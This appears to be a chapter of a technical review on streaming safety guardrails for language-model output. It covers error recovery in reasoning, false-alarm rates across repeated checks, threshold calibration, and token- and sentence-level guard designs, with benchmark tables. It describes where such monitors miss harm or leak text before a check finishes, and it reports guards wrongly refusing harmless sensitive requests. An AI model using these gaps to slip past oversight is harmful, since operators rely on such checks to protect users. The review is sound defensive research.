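*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports how often models answered correctly when their reasoning contained at least one detected failure, which approximates $r$. For reasoning models, the rate was 23% on VisualPuzzles, a set of picture puzzles, and about 46% on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems. In the 100-token example, these rates would raise the share of right answers from 37% to 51% and 66%, respectively. A perfect overseer that stopped each response at its first error and did not try again would lose these additional right answers. Some of the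 detected failures may have been harmless or wrongly identified; if so, the true recovery rate is lower.

Long reasoning does not reliably improve recovery. On VisualPuzzles, the reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as instruct models, which answer without long reasoning first. On MathVista the two did about equally well, and on LogiQA2, a logic test, the instruct models did better.

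Models often recover from an error without correcting it in the text. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in models' reasoning on school mathematics problems. Models from the R1 family still reached the right final answer without correcting the error in 55% to 78% of cases, and explicitly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B explicitly backtracked and recovered in 43% of cases, and in 82% on a harder set. A process reward model should give the planted step a low score in all of these solutions, but discarding every solution with a bad step would remove many correct answers. Models may recover more easily from planted errors than from their own, because they were unlikely to make the planted ones themselves.

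Other experiments found much less self-repair. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested four smaller open models without special training for reasoning. They mostly failed to detect their errors while working, and solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the experimenters pointed to the error. Inserting words that expressed low confidence steered them away from wrong lines of reasoning, so an outside overseer could detect the errors and leave the model to find another approach.

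*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compared how reasoning models and instruct models from the same family handled identical faults in tasks that use software tools. The reasoning models noticed the fault less often, by 6 percentage points for Claude and 17 for Qwen, with a smaller gap for DeepSeek that could be due to chance. They changed their next action about 10 percentage points more often, but recovered no better.

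A model can fail to act on evidence of an error in its own activations. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a solution would turn out correct. It reached an AUC of 0.79 after the first step and 0.95 overall, while a classifier that read only the text reached 0.59. The models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 on wrong solutions and 4.87 on correct ones. Yuan and colleagues could not use the signal to repair the errors, but an overseer could use it to decide which solutions need attention.

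This analysis applies to tasks where only the final answer counts. If a model streams a dangerous instruction and then retracts it, the user has already seen it, so for a guardrail $r$ is close to zero whatever the model writes next.

### False alarms over repeated checks

Now suppose the text is harmless and the overseer makes the mistakes. If each check raises a false alarm with probability $f$, independently of the others, then $K$ checks raise at least one with probability

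$$P(\text{any false alarm}) = 1-(1-f)^K$$

If each check has a 0.1% false alarm rate, checking 500-token responses of 25 sentences each would wrongly flag 2.5% of them when done after every sentence and 39% when done after every token.

The 39% figure is too high for any realistic overseer because the overseer's checks overlap. At token 201 it reads the same text as at token 200, plus one token, so its score usually moves only a little. A harmless passage that looks alarming at one token therefore tends to look alarming at the next few.

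Overlap between tests can make a false alarm much less likely, as a simulation in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2020) shows. Each run drew 100 random numbers from a distribution with a mean of zero. After the 20th number and each later one, a test checked whether the mean of all the numbers so far differed from zero. Each of these 81 tests had a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests had been independent, 98.4% of runs would have had at least one false alarm, but because they reused the same numbers, only 23% did.

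The average number of false alarms per run was 4.1, almost exactly 81 times 5%. Overlap had not made them rarer. It had packed them into fewer runs, with about 18 alarms in each affected one. In general, if $m$ is the average number of false alarms in the responses that have any,

$$P(\text{any false alarm}) = \frac{Kf}{m}$$

The 500-token response gets $Kf = 0.5$ false alarms on average. If these cluster so that each affected response gets about 10, then 5% of responses are affected. If each gets 20, 2.5% are affected, the same as for 25 independent sentence checks. Requiring two flags in a row would remove few of these clustered alarms, since it mostly removes isolated flags.

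We therefore can't tell from $f$ alone how many users an overseer will interrupt. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) makes this point about systems that monitor AI agents. It also affects how to read published detection delays. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* calculates that any detector on RAGTruth with a 1% false alarm rate per token would take at least about 1.3 tokens on average to react. If false alarms were independent, that rate would interrupt 80% of faultless 160-token answers. The scores in that study are strongly correlated from token to token, so the real share would be lower, but we can't tell how much lower from the per-token rate.

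### More chances to catch a fault

Repeated checks also give an overseer more chances to notice a real fault. If each check catches it with probability 0.3, five independent checks catch it 83% of the time. Yu and colleagues measured both sides of this trade by running several classifiers after every sentence on StreamSafe, their test set of safe and unsafe responses that include the model's reasoning:

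| Classifier | F1 on finished responses | Safe responses flagged at any sentence | Unsafe responses caught by sentence 1 | Caught by sentence 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 92% | 59% | 42% | 88% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 95% | 45% | 35% | 95% |
| WildGuard-7B | 95% | 45% | 48% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 7% | 19% | 89% |

Three classifiers that do well on finished responses wrongly flag around half of the safe ones when they run at every sentence. Repeated checking explains only part of this, since GPT-5.5 ran on the same schedule and flagged 7%. The three classifiers are guardrails built to judge complete responses, and an unfinished safe response can look like the start of an unsafe one. GPT-5.5 did worse on two of the other test sets, where it flagged 25% and 29% of safe responses.

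The gains between the first and sixth sentences arise partly because some responses don't become harmful until later. Misses are also correlated, just as false alarms are, because a classifier that doesn't recognise a kind of harm will usually keep missing it on repeated checks. On another test set, WildGuardTest, WildGuard-7B caught 65% of unsafe responses at the first sentence and 79% by the sixth. Six independent checks, each catching 65%, would have caught 99.8%.

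### Setting the threshold for the whole response

An operator can avoid estimating the correlation by setting the share of harmless responses that may trigger any alarm. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) call this share the false-alarm budget, $\beta$, and choose the lowest threshold that keeps the share within budget on a set of harmless responses.

A developer can use 200 harmless responses to set a threshold for a 5% false alarm budget. The developer runs the overseer on all of them exactly as it will run in service, records the highest score in each, and sets the threshold so that no more than 10 of the 200 scores reach it. The highest score already reflects the number of checks and their overlap. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction for the limited sample, which here lowers the allowance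 from 10 responses to 9. The corrected threshold keeps the average false alarm rate within the budget if the sample resembles the live traffic.

An operator who wants high confidence about one particular threshold, and not just a good average, needs more data. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, give the minimum number of harmless examples for a budget $\beta$ and a permitted failure probability $\delta$:

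$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\beta)}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, a 5% budget needs at least 59 examples and a 0.1% budget needs 2,995. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had only 23 independent harmless examples on one benchmark, too few to set even a 10% budget.

Without this calibration, false alarms can far exceed the intended rate. Sadhuka and colleagues tested a language model that estimated, after each action by an AI agent, the probability that the agent would answer correctly. Stopping the agent whenever the estimate fell below 0.40 should have kept false alarms to 40%, but on one set of questions it ended 60% of the successful attempts. Calibrating on each attempt's worst score cut false alarms to 12%, but the share of failing attempts caught fell from 84% to 36%. Their own method, which combines the scores from all the steps so far, caught 78% with 31% false alarms. Schirmer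 and colleagues found a single calibrated threshold competitive with that method on mathematics and harmful content, so the added complexity is not always worthwhile.

A false-alarm budget for the whole response allows very few scattered alarms. De Negri and colleagues calculate that a monitor flagging tokens at random could flag only about 1 in 10,000 and stay within a 5% budget. Their probes, trained to detect responses that get stuck repeating themselves, could flag far more tokens because their flags were concentrated. Within the same budget, a probe on the Apertus model flagged 87% of the tokens after the repetition began.

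The false alarm budget holds only for text like the calibration sample. On new prompts from the same sources, the probes' false alarm rates stayed between 4.5% and 5.6%, but on two unfamiliar sources they fell below 1%. The probes also flagged more tokens in longer harmless responses, so a threshold set on short answers can produce more false alarms on long ones than the budget allows.

If an overseer gives a token the same score whether it checks every token or only sentence ends, its highest score over all tokens is at least as high as its highest over sentence ends. Under the same limit on false alarms, token-level checking therefore needs an equal or higher threshold, and may miss a fault that sentence-level checking would catch at the full stop. The two thresholds are nearly equal when scores change smoothly within sentences, so the extra checks cause few additional missed faults. If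 scores spike on single words, the token-level threshold must be much higher, and the operator gets earlier alarms but lower sensitivity everywhere else.

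## Building a guardrail that judges every token

A guardrail that scores every token can stop a harmful response earliest, but only if its scores on unfinished text are good enough to act on. To build one, a designer has to attach a scorer to a model, find labels for individual tokens and choose a rule for when to stop. The labels are the hardest part, because most safety data has one label for the whole response.

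### A separate guard or a probe

The scorer can be part of a separate model that reads the text, or it can read the activations of the model that writes it.

Qwen3Guard-Stream, the token-level guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, is a separate model. The Qwen team built it from their Qwen3 language models, in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. At each token, a language model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, which it normally uses to predict the next token. The team added classification heads, small extra layers that turn $\mathbf{h}$ into a safety judgement:

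$$\mathbf{y} = \text{softmax}(W_2\,\text{LayerNorm}(W_1\mathbf{h}))$$

Training sets the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, and $\mathbf{y}$ gives the probabilities that the text is safe, controversial or unsafe. "Controversial" covers content on which sensible policies differ. An operator can count it as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). One head classifies the user's prompt at its last token, so a service can refuse before the model writes anything. Another head classifies the response at every token.

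Because the guard never reprocesses earlier text, its running time grew nearly in proportion to the length of the response. The team also ran Qwen3Guard-Gen, a sister model that judges complete text by writing out a verdict, on the whole response so far after every 32 tokens, and its running time grew much faster. *Predict, Don't React* reports that several streaming guards, including its own, StreamGuard, took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. The slowest took slightly less time than Llama 3 8B takes to write a token, so a verdict usually arrives before the next token.

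A probe takes far less computation than a separate guard model. Cunningham and colleagues use the same formula as Obeso and colleagues' entity probe, but apply it to the activations from every layer of the guarded model, because probes that read fewer layers let more attacks through. For a 27-billion-parameter model, they estimate that such a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many.

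The disadvantage of a probe is that it works only with the model it was trained on, so the operator needs a new one for each new model. The operator also needs access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks. A separate guard can read any model's text. Even so, researchers keep developing new probes. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a probe that learns which layers of the model to draw on. One version scores each token from that token's activations alone, and others carry information forward from earlier tokens.

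### Labels from sentences and grammar

The simplest way to label tokens is to copy the response's label onto all of them. Sharma and colleagues did this for their 2025 output classifier, which learned to predict from every prefix whether the full response would be harmful. *Predict, Don't React* argues that copying labels wrongly marks openings such as "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever the response later turns harmful.

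Sharma and colleagues adjusted the training because a service that has stopped a response can't take the decision back. At first they compared each token's own score with the label. Over the first three quarters of training, they gradually switched to the highest score so far. With the highest score, one false alarm early in a harmless response counts against the classifier at every later token too.

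Li and colleagues wanted labels that picked out the harmful part of a response. They tried comparing each word's likelihood under a safety-trained model and an uncensored version of it, and also tried asking a strong model to find the harmful words. Neither method gave reasonable labels when they checked by hand, so they settled on the grammar rule described earlier, which marks the nouns, verbs and adjectives in every sentence that a language model classifies as harmful. If "Heat the mixture in a sealed flask" comes from a harmful response, the rule marks "heat", "mixture", "sealed" and "flask". The same words are labelled safe in a school chemistry lesson, so the guard has to learn the difference from context.

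The resulting dataset, FineHarm, has about 29,000 responses. In the harmful ones, the rule marks roughly a third of the words. Li and colleagues kept a response only if its sentence labels agreed with its overall label, so a benign response could not contain any sentence judged harmful. This filtering reduced the harmful responses from 14,064 to 12,837 and the benign ones from 29,564 to 16,245. The 45% of benign responses it removed probably included many that discuss sensitive subjects safely, the kind most likely to cause false alarms. The test set comes from the same filtered data, so it's probably easier than real traffic.

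Their guard, the Streaming Content Monitor, also learns from the response labels. During training, a second scorer judges the complete response, and an extra loss penalises the guard if that scorer finds harm but no token score is high. If $c$ is the score for the complete response and $m$ is the highest token score, the extra loss is

$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log(1 - c + c\,m)$$

With $c = 0.9$, raising $m$ from 0.2 to 0.95 cuts the loss from 1.27 to 0.05. Without this loss term, the 7-billion-parameter version caught 92% of harmful responses instead of 97%. Li and colleagues discard the second scorer after training, so it adds no delay when the guardrail is running.

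The same 7-billion-parameter base model, trained only on complete responses and run on each growing prefix, caught 98% of the harmful responses but also stopped 37% of the benign ones. The Streaming Content Monitor, whose training included partial text, caught 97% of the harmful responses and stopped 2% of the benign ones.

### Labels from rollouts

Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard both get their labels from rollouts. Qwen3Guard-Stream uses them to detect where the text becomes unsafe, which *Predict, Don't React* calls boundary detection, while StreamGuard uses them to forecast how likely the text is to end up unsafe.

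In the Qwen team's rollouts, Qwen3Guard-Gen judged the continuations, and a prefix passed the test if at least 85% of them were unsafe or controversial, a threshold that agreed well with human annotations in pilot experiments. But some models will continue almost any prefix into harm, so rollouts can make harmless text look dangerous. The team therefore had a large language model, Qwen3-235B, judge the prefix alone, with instructions not to guess what came next. In the earlier notation, with $\hat V$ for the unsafe share of rollouts, the onset is

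$$o = \min\{t : \hat V(x, y_{1:t}) \ge 0.85 \text{ and the judge finds } y_{1:t} \text{ unsafe}\}$$

Tokens before $o$ count as safe. The token at $o$ and all later ones take the response's label, even those in harmless sentences. The labels on those sentences hardly matter, because the guard should already have stopped the response.

Consider again the half-sentence "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", and suppose that 18 of 20 rollouts from it are harmful. It passes the 85% test, but the judge finds nothing harmful in it yet, so Qwen3Guard learns to call it safe. StreamGuard learns to give it a score of 0.9, because its target is the expected harm of the finished response:

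$$V^*(x, y_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y \sim q}\big[\mathcal{O}(x, y_{1:t}, \tilde y)\big]$$

Here $\tilde y$ is a continuation, $q$ describes which continuations are likely, and $\mathcal{O}$ is a judge's score from 0 to 1 for the completed response. In practice, the target is the average score over 16 rollouts, four from each of two Llama 3 and two Qwen2.5 models, and the judge is Qwen3Guard. At the last token there is no continuation left to predict, so the target is the response's own label.

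Training a model to forecast doesn't require a precise onset or a label at every token. When the StreamGuard team labelled only about every eighth position, average F1 stayed at 81.9. Because the labels are attached to stretches of text rather than token numbers, a model that splits text into tokens differently can also learn from them. A version built on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 81.3 after training on targets from another model family.

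### Training without token labels

Cunningham and colleagues kept one label per exchange and changed the loss, to avoid the score of 0.5 that an ordinary loss gives a harmless prefix shared by a harmful and a harmless exchange. They weight each position by how harmful the probe already thinks it is:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

The score $\bar z_t$ is a logit, the raw number that the probe converts into a probability, and $\tau$, set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Suppose an exchange has three positions, with logits of −4, −4 and 3. The probe puts the chance of harm at 2% at the first two positions and 95% at the last. The loss then depends on the exchange's label as follows:

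| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, equal weights penalize the probe for scoring the harmless opening as safe, while softmax weights give the opening almost no influence. If the exchange is harmless, the 95% score is a false alarm, and softmax weights penalize it about three times as heavily as equal weights do. The heavier penalty suits streaming, where a single alarm blocks everything after it.

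They also smooth the scores by averaging the logits over 16 tokens. If 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one jumps to 10, the average is −3.1, a probability of only 4%. Smoothing also delays detection. If the logit moves from −4 to 4 when harm begins and stays there, the average becomes positive only at the ninth harmful token. The smoothed score updates at every token, but it pools a longer stretch of text than the 10-token chunks in Yu and colleagues' delay tests. In use, a running average replaces the 16-token window, so the system stores one number between tokens.

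Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards. Softmax weighting and smoothing each reduced the share of successful attacks, and together they reduced it further, to about 1.4%. At the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations, the probe almost matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

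Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, argue that a guard for complete responses already tracks risk token by token inside its activations, so a designer only has to read it out. They do this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero at any one token. Many features respond to a recognisable subject. For each response, they record the highest value that each feature reaches. They then score feature $j$ by how well it separates unsafe responses ($u$) from safe ones ($s$), using the means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ of those values:

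$$s_j = \frac{\mu_u - \mu_s}{\sigma_u + \sigma_s}$$

A feature that averages 3 in unsafe responses and 0.5 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.25, scores 2. The method keeps the best features, typically 32. At each new token, the system computes a risk score by summing those features' values, each weighted by its score $s_j$, and stops the response when the sum crosses a threshold.

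This method needs a trained autoencoder and labelled responses for choosing the features, although Fang and colleagues call it training-free. Its advantage over token labelling is that an operator whose policy changes can choose new features without retraining the guard. Reading layer 18 instead of layer 9 raised F1 by about 20 points.

The five methods treat the half-sentence about the compound quite differently, even when the response goes on to give a harmful procedure:

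| System | What training tells the guard about "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" |
|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | the nouns, verbs and adjectives are harmful, because the full sentence is |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | every token is safe, because nothing harmful has appeared |
| StreamGuard | the risk is 0.9, if 18 of 20 continuations are harmful |
| Probe, Cunningham and colleagues | the exchange is harmful, but a low score here costs almost nothing |
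| NExT-Guard | nothing about this position; the response's label only helps choose features |

### When to stop

The guard also needs a rule for acting on its scores. Qwen3Guard-Stream requires two flags in a row, and the *Predict, Don't React* experiments on responses use the same rule. The Streaming Content Monitor stops after $k$ flags anywhere in the response. As Li and colleagues increased $k$, the share of stopped responses that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful responses caught fell from 99% to 91%. They suggest a small $k$ for children's services and a larger one for customer support, where false alarms annoy people.

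With a limit on the total number of flagged tokens, longer harmless responses are more likely to reach the limit by mistake. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless tokens, independently of one another. A 160-token response gets 0.8 false flags on average and almost never reaches a limit of 10, but a 2,000-token response gets 10 on average and reaches the limit more than half the time. Under the same assumption, about 5% of 2,000-token responses contain two false flags in a row. Real false flags cluster, so a two-in-a-row rule would be wrongly triggered more often than this. An operator who uses a total count should choose $k$ by testing on responses as long as those the guard will check in service.

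Another option is to check again before acting on a flag. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a guard that blocks the phrase "how to overdose" at its last word, although the text is about preventing overdoses. In the paper's system, a flag from a small streaming guard triggers a second check by the same model with an added adapter. The adapted model predicts roughly how the response will continue, reasons about the whole and gives a verdict. The system blocks the response only if this verdict is also "unsafe".

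They tested this on four sets of sensitive but harmless requests, with GPT-4o writing the responses and GPT-5 judging which ones the system had wrongly refused:

| Guard | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6 billion parameters | 28.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 0.6 billion, reading the prompt and finished response | 17.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion | 11.4% |
| FreoStream, 0.6 billion | 7.2% |

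When Wang and colleagues removed the second check, the rate rose back to 28.7%, so the check accounts for essentially all of the improvement. Of the two small Qwen guards, the one that read the finished response made about two fifths fewer wrong refusals. The larger streaming guard did better than both, which suggests that using a weak guard causes at least as many false alarms as deciding early.

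The second check, which can be up to 1,024 tokens long, runs while the model keeps writing. Unless the service holds text back, a user can read more of a harmful response before the check finishes.

### What streaming costs in accuracy

On seven sets of English responses, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averages an F1 of 83.9 when it reads complete responses and 81.1 when it streams. Both averages use the better score from strict and loose mode on each set. Streaming lowers F1 by 5.9 points on SafeRLHF and 4.8 on XSTest, a set with many harmless responses that resemble harmful ones, but by less than a point on BeaverTails and on the set that includes models' reasoning.

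The Qwen team attributes the gap to the streaming guard's partial view of the text. Their results on prompts suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Both versions read the complete prompt before judging it, yet the streaming version still does slightly worse:

| Size | Loss on responses | Loss on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 4 billion | 1.9 points | 0.2 points |
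| 8 billion | 2.8 points | 1.7 points |

Replacing a written verdict with a classification head therefore seems to cause some of the loss, though the amount varies with model size.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar trade-off in 2025. They compared a classification head with a classifier that receives the text inside a written question and answers by predicting the next word. The next-word classifier worked better for both prompts and responses, with a bigger advantage on prompts. They suggest that the written question makes better use of what the model has already learned, adds no untrained parameters and can describe the task. For responses, they still chose the classification head because it made streaming simpler to implement.

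The choice of safety policy can affect accuracy more than streaming does. On SafeRLHF, switching the full-response 8-billion-parameter guard from strict to loose mode lowers its score by 6.3 points, more than twice the average drop from streaming.

Li and colleagues report that their 1.5-billion-parameter monitor is almost as accurate as the same base model trained and tested on complete responses, with an average F1 of 97.9 across harmful and benign responses compared with 98.2. But they measured this on FineHarm, whose benign examples are unusually clean. When Fang and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter monitor on other response sets, its F1 for harmful responses was 60 on SafeRLHF, 83 on BeaverTails and 80 on Aegis 2.0. Part of the drop comes from those sets defining harm differently, but the FineHarm results are still a poor guide to performance on other data.

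StreamGuard averages 81.9 on six response sets, compared with 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode and 83.6 for strict Qwen3Guard on complete responses. Its 1.5-point lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream doesn't by itself show that forecasting helps, because the two guards also differ in their base models and training data.

### How soon the alarm comes

Li and colleagues report that their monitor needs to see only 18% of a response on average. It stops about half of harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens, and over 80% within the first 30%. Harmful responses in FineHarm average about 415 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. Li and colleagues measure from the start of the response rather than the onset of harm, so these figures show how much text users are spared but not how quickly the monitor reacts.

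The Qwen team compared the timing of the guard's flags with human judgements. They asked people to mark the first unsafe sentence, since annotators seldom agree on the exact token, and dropped responses with inconsistent annotations. The guard's first flag fell inside the marked sentence in about 86% of the remaining 813 responses. In another 569 responses that included the model's reasoning, which is longer and less orderly, the guard detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in 66.8% of cases.

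*Predict, Don't React* reuses the 813 responses with a different measure. An alarm is on time if it comes at or before the end of the marked sentence, late if it comes afterwards, and missed if it never comes. The last column of this table gives the share of harmless XSTest responses that each 8-billion-parameter guard flags:

| Guard | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
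| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, trained on the worst rollout instead of the average | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |

The last row shows that a designer can get more timely alarms by accepting more false alarms. But the standard version of StreamGuard catches more than Qwen3Guard-Stream with about the same rate of false alarms.

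### Whether early alarms are mistakes

StreamGuard's measure counts any early alarm as a success, however early. All 813 responses are unsafe, so a guard that flagged the first word of every response would always count as on time. The false alarms on XSTest rule out a guard that crude, but they don't measure how early the alarms come in responses that do turn harmful.

The data also provide little evidence about this. In 91% of the 813 responses, the marked sentence is the first one, which leaves only about 73 where a guard could raise an alarm a whole sentence too soon. The test mainly measures whether a guard recognises a harmful response by the end of its first sentence. That is useful, but it doesn't show how the guard handles a response that turns dangerous after a long, harmless opening.

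Fang and colleagues studied premature alarms by having annotators mark the explicitly harmful tokens in 300 responses, then comparing the position of the first marked token with that of each guard's first alarm. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor raised many more of their alarms near the beginning of responses than the annotations justified, while NExT-Guard's alarms closely followed the annotated positions. Fang and colleagues conclude that training on token labels teaches guards to react to keywords. Yu and colleagues also complain of frequent false positives from token-level guards.

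Both this result and the Qwen team's 86% can be right, although they seem to conflict. If the first sentence is marked unsafe, an alarm at its second word falls inside that sentence but before the first explicitly harmful word. The annotators in the 300-response test also marked only explicit content, which puts the onset later than judging the whole sentence would.

Fang and colleagues chose 300 responses in which the harmful part was easy to locate, so the sample leaves out the gradual cases where timing is hardest. They also compared overall distributions of positions, so a close match doesn't show that NExT-Guard stops each response at the right place. It could stop some too early and others too late and still match the distribution.

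NExT-Guard's accuracy doesn't settle the matter in its favour. Its average F1 on responses is 84.3, compared with 77.0 for the best of the other streaming guards, but the lead comes from one benchmark:

| Benchmark | NExT-Guard | Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 88.8 | 63.7 |
| BeaverTails | 81.2 | 84.6 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 82.9 | 82.7 |

Without SafeRLHF, NExT-Guard is 1.6 points behind. On SafeRLHF, it also scores more than 25 points above the guard whose activations it reads, although that guard sees the complete response. This may be because the examples Fang and colleagues used to choose features follow SafeRLHF's definition of harm more closely than Qwen3Guard's training did. Reading activations through an autoencoder may still be a good way to avoid token labels, but these scores don't show that it detects harm better in general.

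The downside of an early alarm depends on what the model would have written next. If the response was going to be harmful, the user loses only a harmless introduction. If an accurate forecast gives a prefix a 0.6 probability of leading to harm, stopping 1,000 responses at that point prevents about 600 harmful ones and cuts off about 400 that would have stayed harmless.

The forecast also has to be accurate for the model being guarded, and StreamGuard's targets come from other models. With rollouts from Llama 3 8B alone, 93.8% of alarms were on time and 5.2% of harmless XSTest responses triggered an alarm. With Qwen2.5 7B alone, the figures were 85.9% and 4.4%. If the guarded model often starts to answer a dangerous question and then refuses, many of StreamGuard's early alarms would be unnecessary. An operator should therefore check the forecasts against rollouts from the model in service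 before choosing a threshold.

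## Building a guardrail that checks sentences or chunks

A guardrail can avoid judging half-finished sentences by waiting for the model to complete them. The service must still either hold back or show unchecked text, but working in chunks reduces the drawbacks of both choices because less text is unchecked at any moment.

### Holding back the newest chunk

SentGuard, the sentence-level guardrail from Yu and colleagues, holds text back. It keeps the wait short by checking one chunk while the model writes the next:

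1. The model writes into a buffer that the user can't see.
2. At a punctuation mark, the system closes the chunk and sends the guard the user's request and the whole response so far.
3. The model continues with the next chunk while the guard reads.
4. If the guard passes the text, the system shows the chunk to the user. Otherwise it stops the response or replaces the rest, and the user never sees the flagged chunk.

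Yu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the guard. It writes "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe", then a few words of evidence such as the risk level and type of harm. The verdict comes first so the system can act on it without reading the evidence.

"Sentence" is a loose name for these chunks, because the splitter cuts at commas as well as full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. "Sure, here are the steps." becomes two chunks. The splitter also makes no exception for abbreviations, decimals, web addresses or code, so it splits "2.5 mg" into "2." and "5 mg". These cuts help explain why the chunks average only about 10 tokens.

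The buffer can't hold back text that has already passed a check. If a fault begins at token $o$ and becomes recognisable at token $e$, the user may already have everything from $o$ up to the start of the chunk that contains $e$. Suppose a response leaks the address jane.doe@example.com, and the splitter closes a chunk after "jane." If the guard flags nothing until the "@", the user already has the first name. Similarly, if a dangerous procedure becomes recognisable only at its fourth step, the user already has the first three steps.

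### The delay when checks overlap with writing

Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying test responses as simulated streams. Let $M$ be the number of chunks, $D$ the time for one check and $c$ the time the model takes to write a chunk. If the model pauses for every check, the added delay is $MD$. With 16 chunks and 36 milliseconds per check, that comes to 576 ms. If the checks overlap with writing, the added delay is

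$$(M-1)\max(0,\,D-c) + D$$

The first term is the time spent waiting when a check takes longer than writing the next chunk. The last $D$ is the time for the final check, which runs after all the writing is done. At 160 tokens per second, a 10-token chunk takes 62.5 ms to write, so every check but the last finishes before the next chunk is written, and the total added delay is 36 ms. A guard that reads only the finished response adds the same 36 ms.

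At 320 tokens per second, a chunk takes 31.25 ms, and each check takes 4.75 ms longer than that. Yu and colleagues give the total as 102.5 ms, but their formula yields 107.25 ms. The printed figure seems to count 14 waits instead of 15. Both totals are far below 576 ms.

These totals describe the end of the response. The beginning also arrives later, because the user sees nothing until the first chunk is complete and the guard has passed it. For a 10-token first chunk, leaving aside the time the model needs to read the prompt, the delays are:

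| Writing speed, tokens per second | First words without a guard | First words with SentGuard | Added delay at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 ms | 536 ms | 36 ms |
| 40 | 25 ms | 286 ms | 36 ms |
| 80 | 13 ms | 161 ms | 36 ms |
| 160 | 6 ms | 99 ms | 36 ms |
| 320 | 3 ms | 67 ms | 102.5 ms |

Half a second at the start is noticeable but probably tolerable. The estimate is based on averages, though. A two-token chunk such as "Sure," gives the guard almost no time to finish checking the previous chunk, and each check covers more text in long responses. In a live service, checks for different users may also queue for the same hardware.

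### Training on unfinished responses

To train the guard, Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe, a set of about 8,900 full conversations and 52,600 partial ones. Some of the full conversations pair safe and unsafe answers to simulated harmful requests, and the rest come from the public Aegis 2.0 collection.

They made the partial conversations by cutting responses at chunk boundaries. For an unsafe response of 12 chunks with the first unsafe evidence in chunk 5, the training data would include the prefix that ends at chunk 4 and one shorter prefix, both labeled "safe". The prefixes that end at chunks 5, 6 and 7, and the full response, would be labeled "unsafe". The guard therefore trains on many examples on both sides of the point where its verdict should change. From each safe response, they took one early prefix and the complete text.

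The training loss adds the two kinds of example, with four times the weight on partial responses:

$$L = L_{\text{full}} + 4\,L_{\text{prefix}}$$

These labels take less work than the token labels in the previous section, because an annotator only has to find the first bad sentence and doesn't need rollouts or grammar rules to locate a token inside it. Training took two hours on one GPU.

### How early SentGuard catches harm

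Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two sentences and raised a false alarm somewhere in 7.41% of safe ones. Yu and colleagues compared it with several other guards, including the two 8-billion-parameter Qwen guards. Each cell below gives the share of unsafe responses caught by the second sentence, then the share of safe responses with any false alarm:

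| Test set | SentGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream (tokens) | Qwen3Guard-Gen (complete responses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% / 7.9% | 76.6% / 10.8% | 79.8% / 14.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 98.3% / 15.2% | 92.0% / 15.3% | 95.0% / 20.2% |
| XSTest | 92.3% / 4.6% | 89.7% / 3.8% | 91.0% / 5.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% / 4.5% | 52.8% / 4.0% | 71.5% / 7.9% |
| StreamSafe | 89.7% / 4.8% | 36.9% / 12.6% | 52.0% / 45.4% |

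SentGuard's lead is very large on WildGuardTest and StreamSafe and modest elsewhere. The XSTest percentages are consistent with a set of 78 unsafe responses, so the gap there between SentGuard and the token-level guard is two responses. SentGuard has an advantage on StreamSafe because the test responses come from the same process as its training data.

The false alarm rate of 7.41% comes from test sets full of sensitive subjects. That rate would be far too high for ordinary traffic, but the rate in service should be lower. An operator would have to measure it.

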